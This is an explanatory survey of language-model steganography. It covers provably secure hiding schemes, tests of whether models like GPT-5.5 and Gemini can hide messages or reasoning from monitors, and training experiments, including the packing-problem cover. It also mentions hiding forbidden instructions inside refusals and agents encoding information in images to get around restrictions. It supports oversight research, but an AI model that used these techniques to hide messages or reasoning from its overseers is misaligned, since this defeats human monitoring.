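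With minimum entropy coupling, the text diverged from GPT-2's ordinary output by no more than the computer's rounding error. Arithmetic coding, Meteor and a third method diverged by many orders of magnitude more, and the first two also got stuck in an apparently endless loop in about 3 percent of runs. Minimum entropy coupling with 20-bit blocks hid more bits per token than any of the three on realistic text, speech and images, though computing the couplings took about ten times as long as running the model. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) describes a relative of arithmetic coding that leaves the distribution unchanged at every step, uses almost all of the available entropy and hides up to about 1,550 bits per second with GPT-2.

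Perfect security in this sense makes a text with a hidden message indistinguishable from other texts by the same model. Schroeder de Witt told Scientific American (*AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes*) that observers "might detect that there is AI-generated content" but not whether it contains a message. That is little protection where AI-written text is itself suspicious. In *Assemblage*, Jois, Ruiz and Kaptchuk noted that a message of about 100 bytes needs hundreds of words of generated text, and that long AI-written posts are rare on social media. They proposed hiding messages in AI-generated pictures instead, and wrote that such techniques had not yet moved from research into use against censorship.

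### A text hidden in another of the same length

The methods described so far treat the message as random bits. English text is far more predictable than random bits, so a language model can compress an English message first. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* did this by running arithmetic coding in reverse, and could then hide a paragraph in an unrelated paragraph of similar length. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) used couplings to encode one language model's output in another's.

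*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes a much simpler method, called Calgacus. The program first records the rank of each token in the secret text, which is 1 if the model gave that token the highest probability of coming next, 2 if it gave it the second highest, and so on. It then gives the model a secret prompt on another subject and writes a new text, choosing at each step the token with the same rank as the corresponding token in the secret text. In the paper's main example, the secret text is a protest against Julius Caesar and the prompt introduces a recipe for roast boar.

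| Secret text | Rank | Stegotext |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | How |
| current | 69 | lovely |
| government | 77 | served |
| has | 1 | with |
| repeatedly | 40 | sweet |
| failed | 3 | roasted |

The stegotext continues with "carrots!" and several lines about garlic, olives and mint sauce. A receiver with the same model and the secret prompt recovers the ranks from the recipe, then uses them to recover the protest.

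To test whether such texts are plausible, Norelli and Bronstein took 1,000 Reddit posts too recent to be in the training data of the model, Llama 3 8B. They cut each post to 85 tokens and calculated the probability the model assigned to it. They then chose one average post, one unusually probable post and one unusually improbable one, and hid each in 100 stegotexts, using different prompts. All the stegotexts had probabilities within the range of the real posts, while strings of random words or characters fell outside it. This is a lenient test, because real posts vary so much in topic and tone that their probabilities cover a wide range.

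Most stegotexts were also less probable than the text they hid, because Calgacus preserves the ranks of tokens but not their probabilities. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", for example, Llama 3 assigns "Caesar" a probability above 95 percent. A stegotext would continue with "Caesar" only if the next rank were 1, and only about 40 percent of the ranks were 1 in a newspaper article that Norelli and Bronstein analyzed. So stegotexts will often depart from phrases that any ordinary writer would complete, and a warden with a language model could look for these departures. The same drop in probability appeared with a second model, Phi-3. Calgacus is therefore much easier to detect in principle than a method based on couplings. Norelli and Bronstein deliberately offer no formal proof that it is undetectable.

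Equal length also depends on the secret text being predictable. Hiding a 32-character string of random-looking digits and letters turned the recipe into "The recipe written from deep cooks souls pocket magazine pages years long lost". Such a string can hold 128 bits, far more than 17 words of sensible prose can. Hiding a sonnet written in the dialect of Rome, which Llama 3 predicts poorly, also produced garbled text. In *Semantic Length Limits in LLM Based Steganography*, Ghantous ran 2,600 trials with ten combinations of prompts and found that the text broke down after 20 to 450 tokens, depending on the combination.

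### Why the receiver often gets nothing

All these methods assume that the receiver can reproduce the sender's probabilities. Both must use the same model and the same context, including any prompt that the warden never sees, and both need access to the probabilities themselves. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) points out that existing provably secure methods depend entirely on this access, so they don't work with a chat service that returns only text.

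Even the same model rarely produces exactly the same numbers on different equipment. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and different graphics processors add in different orders. Fleshman measured the effect with three models of seven to nine billion parameters, which wrote comments on news articles. The table shows the share of messages that the receiver decoded with arithmetic coding and with Discop, a provably secure method from 2023.

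| Receiver's set-up | Arithmetic coding | Discop |
|---|---|---|
| Same processor, repeating every step of the sender's computation | 100% | 100% |
| Same processor, reading the whole text in one pass | 0% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Different processor | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed or smaller version of the model | 0% | 0% |

The next-token distributions on the two processors differed by only about one percent on average, but that was enough to break decoding because both methods build each step on the one before. If the receiver places one token in the wrong share of the range, every later division of the range is also wrong. With arithmetic coding, a receiver who had the same model but read the text in one pass recovered only the first five to seven bits correctly.

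Decoding can also fail because the receiver gets the sender's tokens as a string of letters and has to split it into tokens again. In Fleshman's example, the sender's model writes " hel" and then "lo", but the receiver's software reads the single token " hello" and looks up the wrong codes from there on. Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied 29,979 transmissions in *TI-StegoAlign*. In 45.3 percent of those where the tokens came out differently, the first decoding error led to at least three more. They warn that many published success rates are too high because the experimenters decoded from the sender's own tokens. One common remedy is to stop the sender from using any token that might be split differently, but that changes the distribution and so reduces security.

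Rounding can also leave traces that the warden can look for. With 32-bit numbers, arithmetic coding can't assign a narrow enough share to the rarest tokens, so it never writes them. Cao and colleagues devised a test that counts such tokens and compares the count with what the model's probabilities predict. When Fleshman ran it on about 880,000 tokens of each kind of text, the result for 32-bit arithmetic coding was borderline. Cruder versions with 12-bit and 16-bit numbers stood out clearly because they produced far too many of the rarest tokens. But the test also flagged a widely used program for ordinary random sampling, which draws too few of them, so a warden who finds such a trace has to rule out an innocent cause before accusing anyone.

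The best classifier that saw only the words scored only 0.585 even against the 12-bit version, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that used the model's probabilities scored 0.67.

These practical failures offer little protection because engineers can fix them. Fleshman found that decoding worked across the two processors when the sender and receiver both used higher numerical precision, but this was slow, and a warden could eventually recognize the unusual precision from the text. Fleshman's own method works even when the sender's and receiver's computations disagree. Given enough text, it decoded every message in the tests, even when the receiver used a model from a different developer, and none of the detectors found it. For short messages it carried about 0.2 to 0.25 bits per token, so a 32-bit message took well over a hundred tokens.

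### Watermarks

Some watermarks for AI-generated text use the same idea for a different purpose. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed one in which a secret key generates the numbers that would otherwise come from a random draw. The program combines one of these numbers with each candidate token's probability and writes the token with the best result. Each token is still chosen as often as its probability requires. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text contains more tokens with favorable numbers than chance would explain. Fleshman's method draws tokens the same way, but its numbers depend on a message as well as a key. Aaronson's scheme has a fixed key and no message, so the watermark shows only that the text came from that system.

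### The model as an instrument

In all of these methods, the model does the same work as for any other text, and the program outside it holds the message and the key. The model doesn't choose the message or have any information about it. This is why even GPT-2 could carry messages perfectly.

Norelli and Bronstein worry that a company could hide an unrestricted model's answer inside a polite refusal from a safe one. In their example, a user asks how to tamper with a gas meter and receives advice about insulation and the dangers of gas leaks. The user's own computer then extracts the forbidden instructions from that advice, using a small open model that may never have been trained on such instructions. Better safety training for the model that writes the refusal wouldn't help, because it would only make the disguise more convincing.

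There is thus no serious doubt that a program using a good model can produce undetectable stegotext, but this is poor evidence that a model could write such text unaided. Experiments such as those in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) test a different ability, because the model itself receives the message and has to encode it. A model does not control the random draw that selects each word from its probabilities. To be sure of sending a particular word, it would have to raise that word's probability close to one, and doing this often would change the distribution of words, which the best hiding programs leave untouched. The model would also have to work out the code in its own activations.

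## Can today's models hide and read a message by themselves?

When a model hides a message unaided, no outside program selects its words or keeps a key for it. Suppose a user asks for advice about tomatoes and the model has to send the word "lamp" in an acrostic. It could write: "Loose soil drains well. Add compost in spring. Mulch keeps the roots cool. Prune the lowest leaves." The receiver reads the first letter of each sentence.

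Even this small trick requires four things. The model needs a scheme, in this case the acrostic. It needs enough control over its wording to begin the third sentence with M, even if "Water" would be a more likely first word. The cover text has to remain sensible advice, or it will look suspicious to a monitor. The receiver has to know, or guess, that the first letters matter.

Such a trick falls short of Cachin's perfect security, so experimenters apply a looser standard and check whether a second model flags the text as odd. The receiver is usually a fresh copy of the model that wrote the text. Some experiments give the copy a description of the scheme, while others require it to work the scheme out.

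### Why two copies might settle on the same scheme

Imagine two people who cannot communicate and who win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Choosing at random, they would match once in a hundred tries. People do better because many choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such choices, now called focal points, which stand out for reasons unrelated to the prize. A hiding scheme can be a focal point too, because many schemes would work equally well but some are more famous or come to mind more easily.

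Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, measured how well models play games of this kind. They used the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen players made the same choice:

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of players and m_j is the number who chose option j. If six of ten copies chose acrostics and the other four chose four different schemes, the index would be 30/90, or one third.

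The models answered 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options shuffled. When told only to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more often than people did. When told to coordinate, people closed most of that gap, and on the Nottingham questions they agreed clearly more often than the models did.

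Models from the same family coordinated considerably better than mixed groups, because their outputs varied less. More reasoning didn't help. One OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list. Agreement between copies therefore seems to come mostly from shared habits rather than from working out what the other copy will do.

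Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that independent agents often planned the same broad family of schemes but agreed on all the details much less often. Two copies with the same habits may both think of an acrostic, but they can still fail if one builds it from sentences and the other from paragraphs.

### The starting point in 2025

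In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (July 2025, revised October 2025), Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested leading models on passing hidden messages and on hidden reasoning, and varied the help the models had. Several later studies build on this paper.

Zolkowski and colleagues used phrases of one to four words and at most 20 characters as the messages. Tailor and colleagues later reused the phrases and one version of the prompt, in which the writer receives an ordinary request, a phrase and a description of a scheme. The writer must produce an answer that looks normal to an outside monitor but lets another instance of the same model recover the phrase. The writer may think first, but the reader receives only the request, the final answer and the description of the scheme. Zolkowski and colleagues counted a transmission as failed if the reader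 did not return the phrase, and they also had a monitor judge the texts.

Schulz and colleagues summarize the outcome as showing that frontier models could do steganographic messaging. The result on hidden reasoning was much smaller. At best, a model kept track of one two-valued variable, like the lamp that is on or off, through a few instructions to keep or flip it. (Schulz and colleagues, who tried to reproduce this, think it was probably not steganographic reasoning at all.)

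In such a test, the experimenters ask for the hidden message and may supply the scheme. Success therefore shows that a model can do the task when instructed, but is weak evidence of whether it would hide anything unprompted. Hidden messaging has also emerged in training experiments where nobody asked for it, but those need to be considered separately.

### Later models and text

Models released since then can hide short messages in text with little help. Schulz and colleagues tested eight models in July 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model wrote the first one or two sentences of an answer to a real user's question and encoded ten given digits in the formatting. In the harder version, the digits ran from 0 to 4, so the message contained about 23 bits, more than 35 tokens of ordinary Llama 3 text would hold. The experimenters switched off the models' private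 reasoning, so no model could draft and correct its text first.

A monitor, GPT-5-mini, scored each opening from 1 to 10 for anything that seemed to be there for an unrelated reason. Several combinations of model and scheme were accurate and also inconspicuous, with an average score of 3 or less. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent from the first digit to the last. GPT-5.5 could do the task from a description, without worked examples.

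The monitor in this test was a small model that was given only an opening and was not told which features to inspect. Any program that checked the formatting could also have easily found the digits. GPT-5.5 evidently can control its output well enough to send hidden messages, but a determined search might still find them.

### Which side fails?

A transmission can fail because the writer never got the message into the text or because the reader missed it. Tailor and colleagues distinguished these failures in October 2026. They collected 7,200 texts from three small commercial models, 400 for each model under each of six rules. A conventional program that was given the intended phrase then checked whether it could be reconstructed from each text, regardless of the reader's answer.

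Two of the rules were acrostics, one using the first letter of every sentence and the other the first letter of every second sentence. Three rules used standard computer codes (Base64, hexadecimal and binary), and the last replaced each letter with a fixed substitute. The table shows how many phrases out of 400 a fresh copy of the writer recovered.

| Rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
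|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence | 316 | 243 | 395 |
| Every second sentence | 288 | 35 | 380 |
| Base64 | 345 | 330 | 341 |
| Hexadecimal | 290 | 324 | 343 |
| Binary | 20 | 52 | 331 |
| Letter substitution | 152 | 286 | 350 |

Overall, the copies recovered 67 percent of the phrases. The checking program found the phrase in the text in only 168 of the roughly 2,400 failures, so in at least 7 percent of them the reader failed to recover a phrase that was there. In most of the rest, the writer had probably failed to hide the phrase correctly, but the program could recognize only certain patterns and may have missed some phrases.

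The acrostics show most clearly how writers fail. Their rules are easy to state but can require more planning than the model manages. Spelling a ten-letter phrase with every second sentence takes at least 19 sentences. GPT-5.4-mini wrote too few sentences in 337 of 400 cases, and in 46 of the other 63 it put at least one letter in the wrong place. It did much better with the simpler acrostic, getting 78 percent of the required letters right on average, but it completed the whole phrase in only 210 texts.

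High recovery in the Base64 row is weaker evidence of hiding than it looks, because the complete code string appeared in the answer itself in 352 of Claude Haiku's 400 texts and 329 of GPT-5.4-mini's. Anyone familiar with Base64 could spot it there. Weaker models hid even less. In a separate test with more models, Llama 3.1 8B conveyed 9.3 percent of its messages, and most of those appeared in the text in plain words.

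Gemini behaved quite differently under the binary rule. Its copies recovered 331 phrases, yet the checking program at first found no binary code in any of the 400 texts. Tailor and colleagues later found that in many texts an ordinary feature of each word, such as its length, stood for one binary digit. The rule required the phrase to be turned into binary but didn't specify how the digits should appear. Across all six rules, the researchers reconstructed phrases from such patterns in 706 texts, 675 of them written by Gemini. They found no matches when they ran the same procedures on 1,500 texts with the wrong phrases, so coincidence is unlikely. They don't claim that Gemini chose the patterns deliberately.

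One of these texts uses 96 words to encode the twelve characters of "serene lakes", at eight bits per character and one bit per word. It begins "That old union was soon made the first league" and remains stilted throughout. A monitor gave Gemini's texts of this type a higher suspicion score than its ordinary answers in 98 percent of comparisons. For another of the patterns, the figure was only 72 percent, where guessing would give 50. Gemini encoded the phrase successfully in both cases, but its text looked natural much more often with the second pattern.

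When one model has to read text written by another, reading is the step more likely to fail. Three models received the same description of the rule and the same 158 texts, each with a phrase encoded in its word lengths. Gemini recovered 157 of the phrases, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku one. Gemini had written 153 of the texts, so its advantage fits the finding on coordination within model families, but Gemini could also be a better reader in general.

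To find out where the other two models went wrong, Tailor and colleagues took 72 of Gemini's texts and split the reading into steps.

| Help given to the reader | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original rule | 5 | 16 |
| Instructions for finding the hidden symbols | 57 | 30 |
| The correct symbols themselves | 56 | 72 |

The last row uses a slightly stricter measure of success. GPT-5.4-mini decoded every message once it had the right symbols, so its difficulty was in extracting them from the text. When the symbols were hidden in word lengths, neither model extracted them correctly from any of 12 texts, even with full instructions and the exact passage marked. Language models read tokens rather than letters, so counting the letters in nearly a hundred words is probably unusually error-prone for them.

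Models also guess when they read hidden messages. Tailor and colleagues edited some of Gemini's texts to change one letter of the hidden phrase, then gave them to a fresh copy of Gemini. The copy returned the old phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the new one in only four. For example, when "media molds us" became "meeia molds us", it answered "media molds us". When they changed the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was reading the text and then, it seems, correcting what looked like a spelling mistake.

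Because of that habit, the success rates overstate how reliable the channel is. A reader who expects a short English phrase can repair a few wrong letters, and in 294 of the 2,400 acrostics the reader recovered the phrase even though the writer had not placed every letter correctly. The reader could not repair a password or an encryption key this way, because any wrong character looks as plausible as the right one.

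### Fifty messages in pictures

In most of these tests, the reader knew at least the rule for hiding the message. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, without that help. They gave it 50 short messages and told it to hide each one in an ordinary-looking picture by any method it chose. Then, with no prior agreement between the two instances, they showed each picture to a fresh instance of Fable and asked whether the picture contained a message and, if so, what the message was.

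The experiment used pictures rather than text, and the model had been told to hide something. Fable draws by writing SVG, a format that describes an image as a list of shapes with exact positions, sizes and colors, so it controls every detail directly. The reader saw only a screenshot, without the code.

Fable used five families of schemes, all of which represented each letter by a separate visual element. In 33 of the 50 pictures, each letter set the height of one object in a row of similar objects. Of these, 23 were night skylines in which each building stood for a letter and the moon and stars meant nothing. Other pictures used the tilt of objects or their fill colors. One drawing of a lake under a night sky spelled "The monster acts on the moonshine module" in the vertical positions of 40 stars.

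The fresh copies of Fable read 39 of the 50 messages. *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 of 50, but doesn't make clear whether Astra was reading Fable's pictures or its own. When Astra had to hide messages, it favored other methods, including Morse code and acrostics. If it was reading Fable's pictures, a reader doesn't need to be a copy of the writer or prefer the same methods. A difference of five messages in 50 is too small to rank the two models.

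The schemes Fable chose agree far more often than random choices would. With 33 pictures in one family and 17 spread over four others, two pictures picked at random belong to the same family between 45 and 51 percent of the time. The readers succeeded well above that rate, 78 percent of the time. They could do so because a reader who has the picture doesn't need to predict the scheme in advance, and can try one idea after another until the heights or angles spell English. A reader had to work out some details from the picture, since later letters were shown by stars further down in the lake picture but by taller buildings in the skylines.

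Both models had considerable help, since they were instructed to look for a message and could run Python programs to measure the picture. Dellinger mentions a user who had to ask quite leading questions before either model found the message in the stars. A monitor with no reason to suspect a picture might well miss a message hidden in it.

A drawing can also hold much more hidden information than a paragraph, because nothing about a skyline determines how tall each building should be. A star that encodes one of 26 letters or a space can hold up to 4.75 bits, so 40 stars can hold about 190 bits. A program would need about 300 tokens to hide that much at the rate for Llama 3's ordinary text. Fable's success with skylines is therefore weak evidence that it could do as well in prose.

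The lack of a key also limits the danger. By Karpov's version of Kerckhoffs's rule, most of these messages were not hidden from a monitor that runs Fable. Shared habits can't serve as a key against that monitor, because its copy of Fable has the same habits. But it has to check every picture for a message, and Anthropic's or OpenAI's customers may not have such a monitor. Dellinger connects the test with an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI agents encoded information in images to get around restrictions.

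### When the model refuses

Some models refuse to take part in such experiments, and Claude models often do. For this reason, Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of most of their prompting tests and used the six highest-ranked non-Claude models on a public leaderboard, plus two smaller ones. They included Claude Sonnet 5 in one test, built around a packing puzzle, because it did not refuse those prompts, even though they also asked for covert encoding. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 also produced hidden messages in the studies above. Whether a Claude model refuses seems to depend on the model and the request.

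A refusal doesn't show whether a model can do the task. Counting refusals as failures underestimates models that could have done it, and leaving them out means comparing models on different sets of requests. Tailor and colleagues don't score refusals separately, so any that occurred would look like a writer's failure to encode the phrase.

The choice can reverse a ranking of models. *StegoMemory* (Mukhopadhyay and Nair, 2026) asked 13 older models to hide strings such as invented passwords in ordinary answers. On average, the models refused in 20.6 percent of trials, encoded the string incorrectly in 23.5 percent, and encoded it correctly in 56.0 percent. Elsewhere, the paper gives an overall figure of 41.2 percent for correct encoding and doesn't reconcile the two, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

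| | Meta's Llama 3.1 | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 12% | 39% |
| Tried and failed | 30% | 12% |
| Encoded correctly | 58% | 49% |
| Correct among attempts | 66% | 80% |

Llama looks better than o3 across all trials, but worse when only attempts are counted. The last row is more useful for judging what a model could do, though it could mislead if o3 tended to refuse the harder requests, because its attempts would then have been easier than Llama's.

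Refusals also make it hard to compare successive models from the same company. If a new model passes on fewer hidden messages than its predecessor, it may have become worse at hiding them, or its developer may have trained it to decline more often. An outside researcher who sees only the success rate can't tell which. The developer can find out by training a copy of the model to comply and rerunning the test.

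## Can a model reason inside text that seems to be about something else?

In all of these tests, the model had the message before it wrote the text that hid it. A model that uses its tomato advice as a scratchpad for the lamp puzzle still has to work out the answer. It has to do four things at every step, and misreading one state can make every later step wrong.

Schulz and colleagues compared this ability with the two simpler ones it combines.

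| What the model must do at each step | Steganographic messaging | Encoded reasoning | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read back its last hidden value | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compute the next value | No | Yes | Yes |
| Put the value into code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continue an innocent text | Yes | No | Yes |

Both of the simpler abilities have emerged in reinforcement learning against a monitor, but Schulz and colleagues found that the third usually doesn't follow. They suspect the difficulty is doing all four jobs in the same forward pass, which may require internal mechanisms that a model doesn't develop by learning either simpler task. They did not design their experiments to test this explanation.

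### Reasoning or copying?

A model that records the right states may only be copying down what it has already worked out in its activations, and the lamp puzzle is especially easy to solve that way. The lamp's final state depends only on whether the number of presses is odd or even, so the order of events doesn't matter and a model can count many presses at once. Such puzzles belong to TC⁰, a class of problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve at any length, as long as the layers get wider as the problem gets longer.

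Schulz and colleagues therefore also used a shell game. A ball starts under one of five cups in a row. One move shifts every cup one place along and brings the last cup to the front. The other swaps the first two cups and also swaps the last two. If the ball starts in first place, a shift followed by a swap leaves it there, but a swap followed by a shift leaves it in third.

Because the order matters, counting the moves isn't enough. A model could combine neighboring moves in pairs and then combine the pairs, but each doubling of the list adds a round, and a model has a fixed number of layers. Most theorists believe that no circuit in TC⁰ can solve this problem at every length. If they are right, any given model can follow the cups silently for only a limited number of moves before it has to write the position down. The theory doesn't specify that number, so a large model might manage ten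 moves in its activations.

In most of the experiments, the model answered an ordinary question and recorded the hidden states in the formatting of its answer. It wrote the puzzle's solution on the last line, which the experimenters removed before passing the text to the monitor. For encoded reasoning, the model had no ordinary question to answer and wrote only a string of out-of-place words. Schulz and colleagues switched off the models' private reasoning and studied the visible answer because models have limited control over their chains of thought, and a failure there might have come from that limit rather than from an inability to hide reasoning.

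### Asking for hidden reasoning

The easiest way to elicit the behavior is to describe the puzzle and the code in the prompt, with a couple of worked examples. The same eight models that hid digits they were given tried this with ten-step puzzles, where they had to compute the values themselves. They were either accurate or inconspicuous, but rarely both. They typically recorded the first few states correctly and did no better than chance on the rest. We would expect this pattern if a model worked out a few states silently, wrote them down and never read them back.

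The final answers support the same conclusion, since no model did better on the shell game with hidden reasoning than when it answered immediately. GPT-5.5 did better when it could reason openly in odd words, so there was room for improvement. It learned to reason this way from a few examples, but up to five examples of hidden reasoning made no difference.

Comparing encoded reasoning with an immediate answer can mislead if the prompts differ in other ways. Zolkowski and colleagues reported a small gain from encoding in 2025, but their encoding instructions also explained the puzzle again, and the prompt for the immediate answer didn't. When Schulz and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain, they added this explanation without asking for any encoding, and the scores of six out of seven models rose by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points.

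Two models still gained about four or five points when told to encode the states. But neither had encoded them, since decoding their text recovered the states no better than chance, and answers that encoded the states more accurately weren't more likely to be correct. One of the two scored no higher when it wrote an ordinary answer first. Schulz and colleagues think trying to encode may make a model work through the puzzle one move at a time as it writes, even though it never uses the code. A higher score under an instruction to hide reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model hid any.

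### Training for it

Schulz and colleagues next trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning. The puzzle was a lamp with five steps, and the reward for hiding its states was

R = 0.1f + a · (11 − s) / 10

where f is 1 for an answer in the right format and 0 otherwise, a is the share of states that a program could recover from the text, and s is the monitor's suspicion score from 1 to 10. An accurate record in a blatantly odd text earned almost nothing.

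The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. Steganographic reasoning reached 69 percent accuracy and was still at that level after 760 steps. That is above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but a model that got the first two states right and guessed the other three would score 70 percent. The accuracy at each position fits this explanation, since the first state was always correct and the results were close to chance from the third on.

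The penalty for looking suspicious can't explain why steganographic reasoning failed, because messaging was subject to the same penalty and the text with hidden reasoning soon looked entirely innocent to the monitor. A poor choice of code doesn't seem to explain it either. When the model designed its own code for a ten-step puzzle, it reached 98 percent on encoded reasoning and 99 percent on messaging, but stayed between 54 and 59 percent on steganographic reasoning.

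Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, so the model may never have produced the right behavior. Supervised fine-tuning removes that obstacle, because a program writes correct examples for the model to imitate. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models, with up to 975 billion parameters, to keep a running sum of nine numbers, retaining only the remainder after division by three. They also fine-tuned five of the models on the shell game. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95 percent accuracy.

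| Model | Running sum, messaging | Running sum, reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
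| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Models that learned steganographic reasoning needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps to learn it as they needed for messaging. Learning encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps. There is no obvious pattern in which models succeed. For instance, gpt-oss-120B learned to hide its reasoning about the shell game but not about the running sum, which should be easier.

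The failures in the table are not conclusive, because a model can gain the ability suddenly, and a training run stopped before that point would look like a failure. Qwen's accuracy on single values rose slowly for thousands of steps, but it got no complete sequence right until step 4,300. Its accuracy on complete sequences was still below 10 percent at about step 9,500, then passed 90 percent within about 900 more steps.

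### The packing problem

The results changed completely when the cover text was about the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable selection of items that stays under a weight limit. The user asks the model to try a series of random packings, add up the value and weight of each, and report the best. The model can record the hidden states in its choices of what to pack.

Nine models tried this on a 24-step lamp puzzle, with examples in the prompt. GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 states correctly and gave the right final answer in 92 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent when it had to answer without writing anything. The other eight models lost track of the states, most within the first few packings.

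Training also worked. With reinforcement learning, the same Qwen model that had not got past 69 percent went from chance to 100 percent on a puzzle almost twice as long, in about twenty steps. With fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model had a perfect score on messaging at the first test, after 25 steps, and reached 99 percent on reasoning after 50.

In a more worrying version, the reward for the puzzle depended only on the final answer, as it might in ordinary training. The smaller Qwen model learned nothing in 40 steps. By step 30, the larger one, with 397 billion parameters, was getting every final answer right and had begun to record the intermediate states accurately, although it wasn't rewarded for that. The prompt helped it a good deal by explaining the code. The model's text was fairly conspicuous, with an average suspicion score of 5.2, though the score was still falling when training stopped.

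A sentence of gardening advice has to make sense, but any packing is acceptable as a random attempt, so the model can choose packings solely to help with the hidden puzzle. In effect, it is doing encoded reasoning where odd choices look normal. Schulz and colleagues point out that the records of AI agents at work are full of arbitrary choices, including variable names in code, and they recommend that monitors pay special attention to them.

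### Planting an error

To test whether the trained models used their hidden records, Schulz and colleagues changed one recorded value and let the model continue. A model that reads its own record should carry the error forward, while one that works internally from the original puzzle should return to the correct values. They ran this test 20 times at each of nine positions in eight successful training runs.

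In the two packing runs, 84 and 71 percent of the later values followed the planted error. In Qwen's run on the running sum, an error in one of the first four positions affected between 2.5 and 45 percent of the later values, with the share rising at each position, and an error further on affected 80 to 95 percent. The model could apparently recompute three or four steps in its activations and needed its notes after that. The models in the failed experiments also got no further than about three or four steps.

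The other five runs were less tidy.

| Model and puzzle | Followed the error | Returned to the true values | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small, running sum | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, running sum | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Inkling-Small, shell game | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120B, shell game | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, shell game | 32% | 31% | 37% |

The running sum has only three possible values, so guessing would score about 33 percent in every column. Nemotron's result on that puzzle is close to that. The altered text seems to have disrupted it, so its figures are weak evidence of how it normally works. The shell game has five positions, so a guess would follow the error only 20 percent of the time, and all three models clearly exceeded that.

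Schulz and colleagues say they have good but not conclusive evidence that the successful models reasoned through the hidden text, because an altered record is unlike anything in the models' training. The test also covered only trained models. The evidence for GPT-5.5's success with the packing problem is the jump from 46 to 92 percent, and some of that jump could have another source. Writing out 24 packings gives a model much more room for silent computation than answering at once does, and silent computation can help with a lamp puzzle.

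A better comparison lets the model write the same amount of text with nothing hidden in it. Artem Karpov's *NEST* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, and its latest version finds that hidden reasoning gives models no gain over meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots. The two studies used different baselines, but in both, models prompted to reason in hidden text generally got no benefit from what they hid. The packing problem remains the exception. Having GPT-5.5 write 24 ordinary packings before answering would help show how much of its success there came from the code.

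### How far these results reach

Schulz and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what models can learn, because they made the task easier than it would be in real life. They told the models to hide their reasoning, and in most experiments supplied the code and rewarded each correct value. Tracking five cups is also much simpler than planning an escape from a developer's computers.

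They acknowledge that the limit might be too low for two reasons. First, there may be a code that is as easy as the packing choices and works in any text, although they consider this unlikely because the models that designed their own codes didn't find one. Second, they couldn't afford to apply the strongest training to the strongest models, which only a developer with a frontier model and a large budget could do. They tested GPT-5.5 and the other leading models only with prompts, and where some models succeeded and others failed, the more capable model often succeeded.

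The monitor was the same small model as in the messaging test, and it didn't know the codes. The failures are more telling because the models mostly couldn't reason in disguised text even with such a lenient monitor.

### Dots in place of a chain of thought

A model might not need hidden text to keep its reasoning from a monitor. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a tiny model, with 34 million parameters and four layers, to solve problems while writing only dots.

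In one of the problems, called 3SUM, the model gets a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For example, 41, 36 and 33 qualify, because 4 + 3 + 3 and 1 + 6 + 3 both end in 0. A list of twelve numbers contains 220 possible triples. The model reached 100 percent accuracy with dots before the answer, but without them it failed on the longer lists, even after five times as much training.

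The dots carry no information, but the model performs a full set of computations at every token it reads. At one dot it can add the first and second numbers, at the next dot the first and third, and so on. Twelve numbers make only 66 pairs. In the next layer, the model checks at each dot whether some third number completes that dot's pair, and at the end it checks whether there was a match at any dot.

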